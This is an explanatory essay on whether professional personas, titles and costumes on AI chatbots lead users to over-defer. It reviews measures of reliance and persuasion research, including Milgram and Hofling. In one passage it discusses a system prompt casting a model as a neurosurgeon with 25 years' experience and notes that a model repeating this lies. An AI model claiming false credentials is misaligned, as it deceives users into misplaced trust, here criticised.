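# Do Role Costumes and Authority Cues on AI Personas Make Users Defer Too Much?

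## What role costumes and authority cues are, and when deference is misplaced

A persona is the character that a designer gives an AI system: its name, role, look and manner of speaking. Many personas borrow a human occupation. Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023), in *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, studied a chatbot that answered questions about blood pressure. It opened with "Hello, my name is Dr Sarah" and kept the title on every reply that followed. The study compared Dr Sarah with a "Nurse Sarah" and a "Nursing Student Sarah", but not with a nameless chatbot. If a nameless chatbot gave the same answers word for word and fewer users acted on them, the difference would be due to Dr Sarah's title rather than the information about blood pressure.

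The worry about such personas is that people follow the AI's advice more than its accuracy warrants. This combines the claim that professional presentation changes what people do with the claim that the change leaves them worse off. The second does not follow from the first, because a title helps people when it gets them to accept good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

### Kinds of authority cue

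An authority cue is any feature that suggests its bearer has expertise or the right to direct others. A role costume is the visual authority cues of an occupation, such as a white coat on an avatar or a guard's uniform on a robot.

A title serves as a similar cue in text. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert chatbot, identified by the prefix "Dr.", was used to correct another chatbot's false health statement. The researchers chose the prefix because earlier work had linked expert cues to larger changes in belief.

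A credential claim goes further by stating that the AI holds a qualification or licence. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) includes a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) that casts the model as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years' experience at top medical centers. No AI model has had that career, so a model that repeats the claim to a user is stating a falsehood. It is more debatable what users understand by "Dr" alone in a chatbot's name.

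A specialist label, such as "a health assistant" or "trained for tax questions", describes an AI as built for a field, or expert in it, without claiming a human qualification. It is the most likely of these cues to be true, since developers do build specialised systems. However, a specialised system is not necessarily more accurate than a general one.

Institutional setting includes clinic backgrounds, hospital logos and the platform that hosts a chatbot. *Digital health information-seeking behaviors and trust in AI-based physician chatbots*, a survey of patients with hypertension in Saudi Arabia, found that trust in physician chatbots was associated with familiarity with the institutions involved and with beliefs about the system's reliability. The paper recommended embedding such chatbots in Sehhaty, an already trusted health platform, so that trust in the platform would extend to them.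 The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show that the setting caused the trust.

The last cue, an expert manner of speaking, is the hardest to spot because it runs through the whole text. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health with the same facts. The friendly version warned that unfiltered coffee may "mess up your cholesterol levels". The scientific version called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog arteries.

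The style of advice and the label on it can affect people differently. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 US adults advice on eight financial decisions, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same across styles. The label above the advice was correct for some participants, missing for others and wrong for the rest. Style had the broader influence, mostly on how people judged the message and its safety, while an expert label mainly raised their estimate of how much the source knew. Designers therefore can't work out whether to remove a persona's coat, title or tone from an experiment that changes all three together.

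None of these features is part of the model that produces the advice. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) base their account of trust on this separation between a system's actual trustworthiness and the cues its interface presents. Users judge trustworthiness from the cues, often by rule of thumb. They also propose that the industry favour "expensive" cues, which take the maker effort or resources to display and so are harder to fake. A human doctor's title is expensive in this sense because it takes years of training and a regulator can take the licence away, whereas a developer can add the title to a chatbot in a few keystrokes. People who have sensibly learned to listen to doctors may then listen to the chatbot in the same way, even though it lacks the medical training and licence that justified the habit.

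### Trust, compliance, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, and researchers measure it by asking people about it. Biro and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with the statement "I trust the chatbot" on a seven-point scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI applications, and a three-item short form that predicts people's intention to rely on a system. Intention is closer to behaviour than trust is, but it is still self-reported. Kapadia and colleagues, for example, asked participants whether they would feel comfortable following the advice in the story character's position.

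Compliance is doing what one is asked or told to do, and it is measured by counting the people who do it. People can comply without believing the instruction is wise. For example, a visitor may leave a building because a guard says so, even if they think the guard is wrong.

Reliance is acting on advice, and it takes more care to measure. The simplest method is to count how often a person's answer matches the AI's, but this includes answers the person would have given anyway. Most researchers now have participants answer alone, see the advice, and then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Researchers can use it to calculate the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice.

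Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 20, is advised 40 and settles on 35 has moved 15 out of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75.

Deference is putting another's judgement in place of one's own because of who or what the other appears to be. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two philosophical views of how it should work. On the first, preemptionism, a reliable authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons, because if an adviser reliably does better than you, mixing in your own opinion makes the result worse. On the second, which Lange defends, the verdict is a strong reason to be weighed alongside the person's own. Lange argues that a user should defer by default to an AI with an established advantage.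 The user should hold back when the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, when the AI shows systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user knows something the AI plausibly did not consider. A persona's costume, such as a white coat, has no bearing on any of these conditions.

Nobody can observe deference directly. Two users may both switch to Dr Sarah's answer, one because the explanation was convincing and the other because of the "Dr". To separate these, an experimenter can keep the words fixed and vary only the cue. Any difference between the groups in how often users switch is then due to the cue.

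### Why higher trust does not settle it

If users rated Dr Sarah half a point higher than the nameless chatbot on a trust scale, that would not by itself show harm, because trust ratings only loosely predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust-type ratings and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they distrusted AI for its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

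Even if better scales made ratings track behaviour perfectly, a rise in trust could be a correction for too little trust. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets and found that people who initially disagreed with correct AI advice switched to it only 34% of the time. Such people might decide better if they trusted the AI more. The half-point rise in trust is therefore compatible with better decisions, worse decisions or no change in decisions.

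### A test for misplaced deference

Misplaced deference is deference that the source's accuracy does not warrant. It shows most directly when people accept wrong advice that they could have rejected. Turning that into a test takes three quantities. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy, *r* the share of right advice that users follow, and *w* the share of wrong advice that they follow, where following means ending up with the answer the adviser gave. If there are only two options, a user who turns down wrong advice lands on the right answer. The chance that the user ends up right is therefore

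a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

The first term covers cases where the advice is right and the person follows it, and the second covers cases where the advice is wrong and the person rejects it. With three or more options, the second term overcounts good outcomes, since a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another.

Here is the formula at work on invented numbers, for a plain chatbot and the same chatbot in a role costume:

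| | Plain | In costume |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (*r*) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wrong advice followed (*w*) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| User ends up right if *a* = 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| User ends up right if *a* = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The costume has the same effect on behaviour in both bottom rows, but it helps users of an accurate chatbot and hurts users of an unreliable one. The gain on right advice, 0.10·*a*, equals the loss on wrong advice, 0.20·(1 − *a*), when *a* = 2/3.

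This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which is hardly true in medicine. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much damage as missing right advice, the break-even accuracy rises to about 0.91, and the costume does slight net harm even on the chatbot that is right nine times in ten. So for high-stakes advice, a designer cannot defend a costume just by pointing out that the model is usually right.

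The arithmetic also shows that the track-record argument has merit. A user who accepts everything is right as often as the adviser, which is 90% of the time with the better chatbot, compared with 76% in the table. If all you know about an adviser is that it is right nine times in ten, and you can't spot its errors, it is sensible to accept all its advice even though some of it will be wrong. This is why the definition of misplaced deference includes the words "could have rejected".

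To tell whether a user's deference was misplaced, researchers need the answer the user gave before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four informative outcomes. When the user starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the user starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the original answer is incorrect self-reliance. If the user and the AI agree from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance.

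Suppose 60% of users would answer a question correctly on their own and the other 40% would give the wrong answer. If a plain chatbot recommends that wrong answer and 40% of users agree with it, it may not have misled anyone. If 60% agree when the chatbot has a role costume, the extra 20 points must be users who gave up the right answer, a third of those who would have been right on their own.

Berger and colleagues' accuracy formula looks different because it includes the user's own accuracy and counts hits and false alarms only when the user and the AI disagree. The two formulas give the same result if, as Berger and colleagues assume, users never abandon an answer that the AI shares.

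### Accepting more, or telling apart less

A costume could raise *w* by making people readier to accept advice of every kind or by making them worse at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory separates these two effects, and Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. Following right advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The ability to tell right advice from wrong, written d′, is z(*r*) − z(*w*), where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The general leaning toward accepting or rejecting advice, written *c*, is −½[z(*r*) + z(*w*)], and lower values mean people are readier to accept it.

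In the invented example, *d′* calculated from *r* and *w* falls from about 0.78 to 0.59, and *c* moves from −0.14 to −0.55, so the costume both reduces people's discernment and makes them readier to accept. If their discernment had stayed the same, a rise in *r* to 0.80 would have come with a rise in *w* to about 0.53. Lost discernment accounts for the rest of the rise in *w*, about seven percentage points.

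*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats difficulty telling situations apart as a separate source of loss. The distinction matters for remedies because a general warning might make people less ready to accept advice but would not obviously help them recognize bad advice.

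*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a cruder summary, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. In the example, this ratio (*r*/*w*) drops from 1.75 to 1.33 with the costume. The ratio is handy, but it leaves out the adviser's accuracy, so the costume looks harmful by this measure even at *a* = 0.9, where users are right more often with it (if all mistakes count equally).

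### What a study has to include

All of these measures need *w*, which a study can estimate only if some of its advice is wrong. Many well-made experiments include no wrong advice. In the health education experiment, an intensive care nurse responsibly checked Dr Sarah's answers before any student saw them, so even students who deferred strongly to the title would have been deferring to sound information. Kapadia and colleagues used the same recommendation with every style and label. That is the right way to isolate the effect of presentation on judgement, but it cannot show whether an expert tone makes people accept bad financial advice.

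Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instead varied accuracy, using AI assistants that were right always, half the time or never. They did not vary the assistants' professional roles.

Degachi and colleagues both varied the persona and planted a factual error in one of the three turns of each conversation, changing which turn contained it. The study's weakness is its small sample. Each of the 57 participants saw one wrong statement, which gives fewer than 30 observations of *w* per persona if the groups were about equal. An experiment of this design would need roughly 95 people in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting even the large increase in the invented example, from 0.40 to 0.60.

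## Why a professional role might change how people treat an AI

A small experiment on personas is easier to interpret if there was good reason beforehand to expect a particular result. Psychologists and communication researchers have suggested several ways a professional role could affect users, mostly before chatbots like Dr Sarah existed. On some accounts people treat the chatbot's title much as they treat a human doctor's, while on others the title makes no difference or puts people off.

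### Source credibility and the effort of checking

The oldest explanation is that people more readily accept claims from sources they trust. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on current controversies, such as whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription. They kept each article's text the same and varied the source named at the end. Some students read that the antihistamine article came from a medical journal, which 95% of the class had rated trustworthy, while others read that it came from a popular magazine, which 6% had rated trustworthy.

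The net share of cases in which opinions moved toward the article was 23.0% with trusted sources and 6.6% with distrusted ones. Students scored nearly the same on a factual quiz (84.0% and 81.5%), so they had learned about as much from both kinds of source but were more likely to accept what they read from trusted ones.

This gap probably overstates what a title would add to a nameless chatbot. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, and they attributed the difference mainly to students rejecting sources they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Presumably few people distrust a nameless chatbot that much.

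Later psychologists studied when a source's reputation matters. In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds either by thinking through the arguments (the central route) or by reacting to a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise (the peripheral route). They take the central route when they are both motivated and able to weigh the arguments.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motive on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording that gave either eight strong or eight weak arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation. The arguments supposedly came from either a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a high-school class. Half the students were told that the exam might start the following year, and the other half that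 it was ten years away.

The weak arguments in this experiment most closely resemble bad advice. When the exam was ten years away, students' attitudes averaged 0.25 on a standardised scale if the weak arguments came from the commission, and −0.64 if they came from the school class. Attitudes were only slightly more favourable after the commission's strong arguments, averaging 0.40. When the exam was a year away, the averages for weak arguments were −0.38 for the commission and −0.58 for the class, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a chatbot's title works the same way, it should make users more likely to accept bad advice mainly on questions they don't care much about.

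Someone asking a medical chatbot about their own chest pain usually can't judge a cardiologist's reasoning, however much they care about the answer. They may instead rely on what Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, called a heuristic, a learned rule such as that experts' statements are usually true. Chaiken's own experiment varied how likeable the speaker was, not how expert. But Chaiken warned of a problem very close to misplaced deference, in which people who overuse such rules accept conclusions they would have correctly rejected after studying the arguments.

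In Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people put effort into checking only until they are as confident as they want to be (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015, *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*). If "Dr" alone makes a user that confident, the user has no reason to examine the advice.

A professional title may still influence people who examine an AI's advice carefully. Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, had participants judge a new answering machine from a description attributed to either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a Kmart promotional leaflet. When the decision was important and the arguments were clearly weak, participants disregarded the magazine's reputation. When some arguments were strong and others weak, the source influenced what participants thought of the product's features.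 Much medical advice is ambiguous to a layperson, so a title could keep even a careful reader from noticing a subtle error, though it may do little to hide an obvious one.

A title might also help by making people pay more attention. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, describe a study by Puckett and colleagues in which participants weighed arguments more carefully when the source was socially attractive, so they agreed more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. If "Dr" had the same effect, users would get better at telling good advice from bad.

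However, Kruglanski and Thompson mainly wanted to challenge the idea of two routes. They pointed out that in the best-known studies, the cue was typically short and easy to understand, and never came after the arguments, which were usually longer. Unmotivated people may have used the cue simply because it took little effort to read.

To test this, they described the source in a one-page résumé. Expertise now mattered only to students whom the proposed exam might affect. On a scale from −4 to 4, these students' attitudes averaged 0.22 when the source was an expert and −0.95 when the source was not. The other students showed no reliable difference. In a second experiment, the résumé had no reliable effect on students who were memorising a nine-digit number as they read.

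This objection changes who we should expect to be at risk. A two-letter title could sway even a distracted user, but a long credential claim, like the neurosurgeon persona's, would mostly sway people who read closely, and they often have the most at stake.

The advantage of a trusted source can fade with time. Four weeks after the Yale students read the articles, the net change in opinion was about 12% for trusted sources and 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss thought that students no longer spontaneously connected the articles with their sources, and expected a reminder of the source to prevent this convergence. Dr Sarah's title is such a reminder, and it appears on every reply. Even if its effect did fade over several weeks, a user could take the wrong pill the same evening.

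### Computers as social actors

These theories are about human authors and publications, so whether they apply to a chatbot depends on whether people treat machines as they treat each other. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that they do, calling people's dealings with computers and television "fundamentally social and natural". They thought this was true of everyone and that people could not stop it by thinking about it. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attributed it to habit, arguing that people mindlessly apply social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. Telling users they are talking to an AI would not necessarily stop this, because the habit doesn't depend on mistaking the machine for a person.

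The experiment most relevant to professional roles used television sets. Some participants watched news and entertainment on "specialist" sets, one for each kind of programme, while others watched the same segments on a single "generalist" set. Dourish's review of *The Media Equation* reports that the specialist group rated the news as more informative and objective, and the entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable. The label affected how viewers judged the content, even though a television set has no expertise in the news it shows.

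If social rules carry over like this, users should defer to Dr Sarah in much the same circumstances as to a human doctor, even if they know they are using software. Lifelike personas should also have more influence than plain text. In 1992, Nass told the Stanford University News Service that better voices and displays would increasingly lead users to treat computers as human.

Dourish accepted the results but doubted that they justified such a broad conclusion, partly because of the "social rules" that Reeves and Nass relied on. Viewers in the television experiment may not have been following a social rule. People expect a bread knife to cut bread better than an all-purpose knife, and viewers may have applied the same belief about specialised tools. If so, the experiment is evidence that specialist labels such as "a health assistant" affect people, but not that human titles or white coats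 do. It also measured opinions of the content, not whether anyone acted on false information.

Familiarity could also weaken the effect. Reeves and Nass wrote in the 1990s, and people who have used chatbots for years may have learned separate habits for dealing with them.

### The machine heuristic

Users might instead trust an AI because it is a machine rather than a person. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls this the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and precise than people. Signs that a source is a machine trigger this shortcut, just as signs of expertise trigger "experts know best". If users already believe a nameless chatbot for this reason, a title adds little. It might even make the chatbot less credible by reminding users of a fallible human doctor.

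On this account, users might follow a great deal of wrong advice from both Dr Sarah and the nameless chatbot. An experiment comparing the two would then show no effect of the title, even though misplaced deference was common, and removing the title would not reduce it.

But AI probably doesn't start with so much credibility. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people were reluctant to switch to correct AI advice, so a title could still raise acceptance considerably.

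The machine heuristic also covers only part of what people want from a professional. Precision is reassuring in an answer about a dose, but a patient may still doubt that a machine understands their circumstances, and a humanlike doctor persona could ease that doubt. So the heuristic is a more plausible reason for titles to fail to influence users on numerical questions than in therapy.

### Authority with an institution behind it

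A guard's uniform works differently from a doctor's title, because a guard doesn't have to know more than the people who obey. In *Social Influence*, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) separate authority that comes from a person's own expertise from authority that comes from their position in an existing social hierarchy, a distinction they trace to French and Raven.

On the legitimacy account, pedestrians in Bickman's experiments obeyed a stranger dressed as a guard because they assumed that some institution had given the guard the right to wear the uniform, would back up the order and would punish any abuse of it. A robot in the same uniform holds no rank and has no job to lose. If the account is right, users who realise this will ignore the costume or resent a machine that claims a right to direct them. Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, in which a robot was less persuasive as an authority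 figure than as a peer, fits this account.

A white coat should keep more of its influence than a guard's uniform when a robot wears it instead of a person, as long as people read the coat as a sign of knowledge. Either costume should have more influence if people can see that a real hospital or security service has deployed the robot.

The trouble with this account is that people often don't check who authorised a uniform. In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants followed distressing orders from an experimenter in a lab coat. Cialdini and Goldstein say these experiments show how much harm an illegitimate authority can do by posing as a legitimate one. They add that people fall for fake experts partly because they rely on rules of thumb and partly because they think such tricks won't work on them. If a costume influences people before they think about the institution behind it, it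 may not matter if there isn't one.

Pressure does not always provoke resistance. Cialdini and Goldstein cite research by Emans and colleagues in which supervisors who used both forceful and non-forceful methods were the most likely to get compliance. Those supervisors had real positions, though, so their success may not extend to a robot that only wears a uniform. Cialdini and Goldstein also note that few obedience studies are experiments that measure behaviour, probably because of ethical limits on what researchers can do to participants.

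### Expectations and disappointment

A professional title may also raise the standard people hold an AI to. When a chatbot called Dr Sarah misunderstands a simple question, users compare it with a doctor and are more disappointed than they would be by a plain chatbot. Khadpe and colleagues' experiment with chatbot metaphors supports this, since people rated the system more favourably after use when its description had implied less competence. The title should therefore increase reliance at first and reduce it after visible failures, possibly below that of a nameless chatbot.

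This fits with Chaiken and Ledgerwood's view that people use a heuristic only as far as they consider it reliable. They describe an experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students saw a poll of other students' opinions on a proposed exam, based on either ten or 1,000 people. Only students with a personal stake gave more weight to the larger poll. By analogy, users with the most at stake should be the quickest to stop trusting a doctor persona that keeps getting things wrong.

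However, people can't be disappointed by errors they don't notice. A user will see that a chatbot has forgotten an earlier question but may not see that a dose is wrong. High expectations can make such errors harder to spot, just as a trusted source affected how Chaiken and Maheswaran's participants interpreted mixed evidence. Disappointment probably protects people from a clumsy chatbot much better than from a fluent one that gives bad advice.

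### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations could be right. A title might raise acceptance on the first day and lower it after a month. It might also raise acceptance of a health chatbot, while a guard's uniform has no effect on acceptance of a robot. Hovland, Weiss, Petty and Chaiken were not writing about AI, so some of the predictions below extend their theories.

| Explanation | Effect of the role | For whom | With wrong advice | After repeated use |
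|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility and two routes | Carries over | Mostly people without the motive or knowledge to check; close readers too if the credentials are long | More acceptance, especially of subtle errors | Fades unless the cue keeps appearing |
| Computers as social actors | Carries over | Nearly everyone, more so with lifelike personas | More acceptance, as with a human professional | Persists while the habit lasts |
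| Machine heuristic | Adds nothing, or backfires slightly | People who already think machines are objective | High acceptance with or without the role | Still little difference |
| Legitimacy | Adds nothing or backfires, unless a real institution stands behind the AI | People who consider who authorised it | No extra acceptance, perhaps less | Little change unless the institutional backing changes |
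| Expectation | Carries over, then backfires | People who notice failures | More acceptance until errors become obvious | Falls, perhaps below a plain chatbot |

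## What uniforms, titles and white coats do when people wear them

An AI in a role costume can gain no more influence from it than a person would. Researchers have measured the influence of guards' uniforms by watching what people do on the street, but they have mostly studied white coats by asking people what they think of someone in a picture. The evidence is therefore weaker for white coats, the costume closest to that of a chatbot like Dr Sarah.

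### Bickman's guard

Bickman (1974), in *The Social Power of a Uniform*, had a man dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stop pedestrians and tell them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. Bonsor, in *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, adds that four men of similar build took turns giving the orders to 153 pedestrians. The civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, and the guard had a badge but no gun. The milkman is a useful comparison because his uniform gave him no authority to give orders.

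People complied more with the guard than with the civilian or the milkman, but popular accounts contradict each other on how much more. Put This On's *The Roots And Perception Of Police Uniforms* (2020) gives compliance of 19% for the civilian, 14% for the milkman and 38% for the guard. Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge* gives 33% for the civilian and 89% for the guard on the parking-meter request alone. If each request went to about a third of the pedestrians, both accounts can be right only if the guard and the civilian did equally well on the other two requests, with about one person in eight obeying. Bickman's own summary mentions no such exception. The direction of the result is safe, but these percentages are too uncertain to support an argument.

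Bickman tested whether people obey a guard because they fear what will happen if they refuse, with another 48 pedestrians and using only the order about the dime. The guard or civilian gave the order, then either stayed nearby or walked off before the pedestrian had done anything. The guard's power was the same whether he stayed or left, and Bickman concluded that it most likely rested on legitimacy.

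That conclusion is uncertain, because splitting 48 people across four combinations leaves groups of about twelve, which could easily hide a moderate effect of surveillance. The stranger who needed the dime was presumably still there, so anyone who walked away from the guard's order also had to walk away from the stranger. Bickman also gave questionnaires to college students, and they did not see the guard as more legitimate or more powerful than the milkman or the civilian, so either people don't know what makes them obey a uniform or legitimacy is the wrong explanation.

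Fear of punishment probably matters in other settings. Police1, a trade publication for police officers, describes a study in which drivers made far fewer illegal turns when someone in a police-style uniform stood near the corner. The uniform was not from any local force, and the person wearing it had no badge or weapons. Nobody gave the drivers an order, and the obvious reason to drive carefully was the risk of a fine.

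Bickman measured compliance, and whether any of it was misplaced is debatable. Giving a stranger a dime is a small kindness whoever suggests it. The bus stop case comes closest to bad advice because, in Bonsor's account, the man told people it was illegal to stand there, a claim they could have doubted.

### A uniform does more than good clothes

Bickman's civilian was already well dressed, which suggests that looking respectable is not enough. Bushman tested this more directly in *Perceived Symbols of Authority and Their Influence on Compliance* (1984). A man dressed as a tramp, in a suit or in uniform told pedestrians to hand over money for a parking meter. According to the NZ Herald, 45% complied even with the tramp.

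Four years later, in *The Effects of Apparel on Compliance*, Bushman repeated the experiment with a woman giving the orders. Behaviour Change (2014), a blog on persuasion, reports that 72% of people complied when she wore a uniform, 48% when she wore formal clothes and 52% when she was scruffy. Compliance was therefore at least 20 percentage points higher with the uniform than with either other outfit, and formal clothes gave her no advantage over scruffy ones. A smart suit on an avatar may likewise not make users more deferential.

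The uniform was dark blue and vaguely military, and it did not identify any organisation. If legitimacy explains its effect, people must have assumed that the wearer represented some institution. A costume may therefore work even when no real hospital or security service stands behind it.

Bushman also asked people why they had complied. In 1984, those who obeyed the man when he wore a uniform commonly answered that he had told them to, while those who obeyed him when he wore a suit or dressed as a tramp more often said it was the right thing to do. In 1988, however, unquestioning obedience was the most common reason for complying with the woman, whether she wore a uniform or formal clothes, even though formal clothes had not raised compliance. These reasons are a poor guide to what the clothes did, because people gave them afterwards and only those who complied gave them.

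A small campus experiment even found the reverse. In *Dressed to Influence*, Damon showed students a video of a young woman reading five directions for filling in a test, such as using a blue pen. Students followed an average of 1.06 directions when she wore professional clothes and 2.17 when she wore casual ones. The study is relevant to AI personas because a person on video is closer to an avatar than a guard on a pavement is.

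But most of the 1.1-point difference could come from something about how the sessions ended. In the professional group, nobody followed the direction to turn the test over at the end or the direction to leave it on the desk, while 34% of the casual group followed each. Those two directions account for about 0.7 points of the difference. A separate group of students also rated the professional outfit below the midpoint, at an average of 2.73 on a scale from 1 (casual) to 5 (professional). At most, the experiment adds to Bushman's evidence that smart clothes without a role do not make people more compliant.

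### Milgram never tested the coat

Milgram's experiments are the usual evidence that people will do terrible things for a man in a lab coat. Participants believed they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for each mistake, in steps up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results of all 23 versions. These are the ones that bear on authority:

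| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room, experimenter present | 25 of 40 |
| The same, but the learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Heart-trouble version with different actors | 20 of 40 |
| Heart-trouble version in a dingy office in Bridgeport, away from Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
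| Experimenter leaves, fellow participant has authority to set the shocks | 11 of 20 |
| Experimenter leaves, fellow participant only suggests the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Participant chooses the shocks | 1 of 40 |

No version changed only the experimenter's clothes. In the closest one, an actor posing as a fellow participant suggested the shock levels, and only 20% of people went to the end. This version removed the order as well as the scientist's status, because participants were still free to choose the level, though textbooks often cite it as proof that ordinary men lack the authority of scientists. When the experimenter put the fellow participant in charge, 55% went to the end, not far below the 62.5% with the scientist in the room. Haslam and colleagues therefore think the missing order explains the low figure better than the missing status does. The 20% and 55% figures are imprecise because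 each comes from only 20 people.

Milgram's Bridgeport version is also weak evidence that prestige increases obedience. Obedience was 47.5% there and 65% with the same script at Yale, but it also fell to 50% at Yale when Milgram changed only the actors. When Haslam and colleagues analysed the versions together, they detected no effect of the setting.

The experimenter's presence mattered much more. Full obedience dropped from 62.5% to 22.5% when he left the room. In 2024 Dolinski and Grzyb tested presence separately, with 40 people in each of four arrangements. Having the experimenter in the room raised obedience, while having the learner there reduced it. By contrast, people still gave the dime when Bickman's guard walked away. Perhaps an authority needs to stay present only when people badly want to stop.

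Haslam and Reicher (2012) offer a rival account in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, arguing that participants continued because they identified with science and its goals. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) They point out that participants tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, and typically refused when he told them they had no choice. If authority triggered obedience automatically, the direct order should have worked best.

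Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested this idea online with a less disturbing task. They asked 198 postgraduates to pick an insulting adjective for each of 30 groups in photographs, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. Some saw a banner for a "Cognitive Neuroscience Research Group" with a picture of a brain, and others saw one for a social science group. Those who saw the neuroscience banner completed 22.8 photographs on average, and those who saw the social science banner completed 18.1. A second experiment found the same effect, but a third, in late 2020, did not. Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then.

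The researchers attribute this to identification, but they varied a label and a picture on a screen. The first two experiments are therefore also evidence that a simple institutional cue can keep people at an unpleasant task longer, with no human authority present.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, consider the evidence for identification very weak. They argue that people rebelled when told they had "no other choice" because the experimenter had promised that they could leave at any time. They also object that in an earlier version of the adjective task, participants harmed nobody and felt no real pressure from an authority. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, ran a shortened Milgram procedure in university and non-university settings, presenting the study as either science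 or marketing. Neither the setting nor the stated purpose significantly changed obedience.

That is a real problem for the identification account, but it may not refute it. The shortened procedure stops at 150 volts, and in Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment 36 of 40 people in the classic role got that far. When nearly everyone obeys, a more prestigious setting can't raise obedience much. But neither side of this dispute attributes much of the obedience to the coat. Milgram's results are better evidence for the effects of explicit orders and a person in the room, and a chatbot can provide only the orders.

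### A doctor's order by telephone

A title can influence people even when they can't see what the person using it is wearing. Hofling and colleagues (1966), in *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, had an unknown "Dr Smith" telephone 22 nurses on hospital wards and tell each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The drug was unfamiliar, its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital policy did not allow doctors to order medication by telephone. An observer stopped 21 of the nurses after they had set out to give the capsules, which were in fact harmless.

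This is much closer to misplaced deference than giving someone a dime for a parking meter. The order was wrong and the nurses had what they needed to reject it, so the share of wrong advice followed (*w* in the earlier formula) was about 0.95.

Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, got a very different result. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose, a *w* of about 0.11. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and the order came in the name of a doctor known at the hospital. The nurses were also free to consult colleagues.

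On the legitimacy account, a known doctor should have had more authority than a stranger on the telephone, but nurses complied with the known doctor far less often. Knowledge of the drug and the chance to ask someone seem to have outweighed the title. We can't tell which mattered more, because Rank and Jacobson changed both at once, and hospitals may have changed in the eleven years between the studies. Neither study shows how much the title "Dr" contributed, because neither included a caller who gave the same order without it. Unlike patients using a chatbot, nurses also have a professional duty to carry out doctors' orders.

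### White coats and stethoscopes

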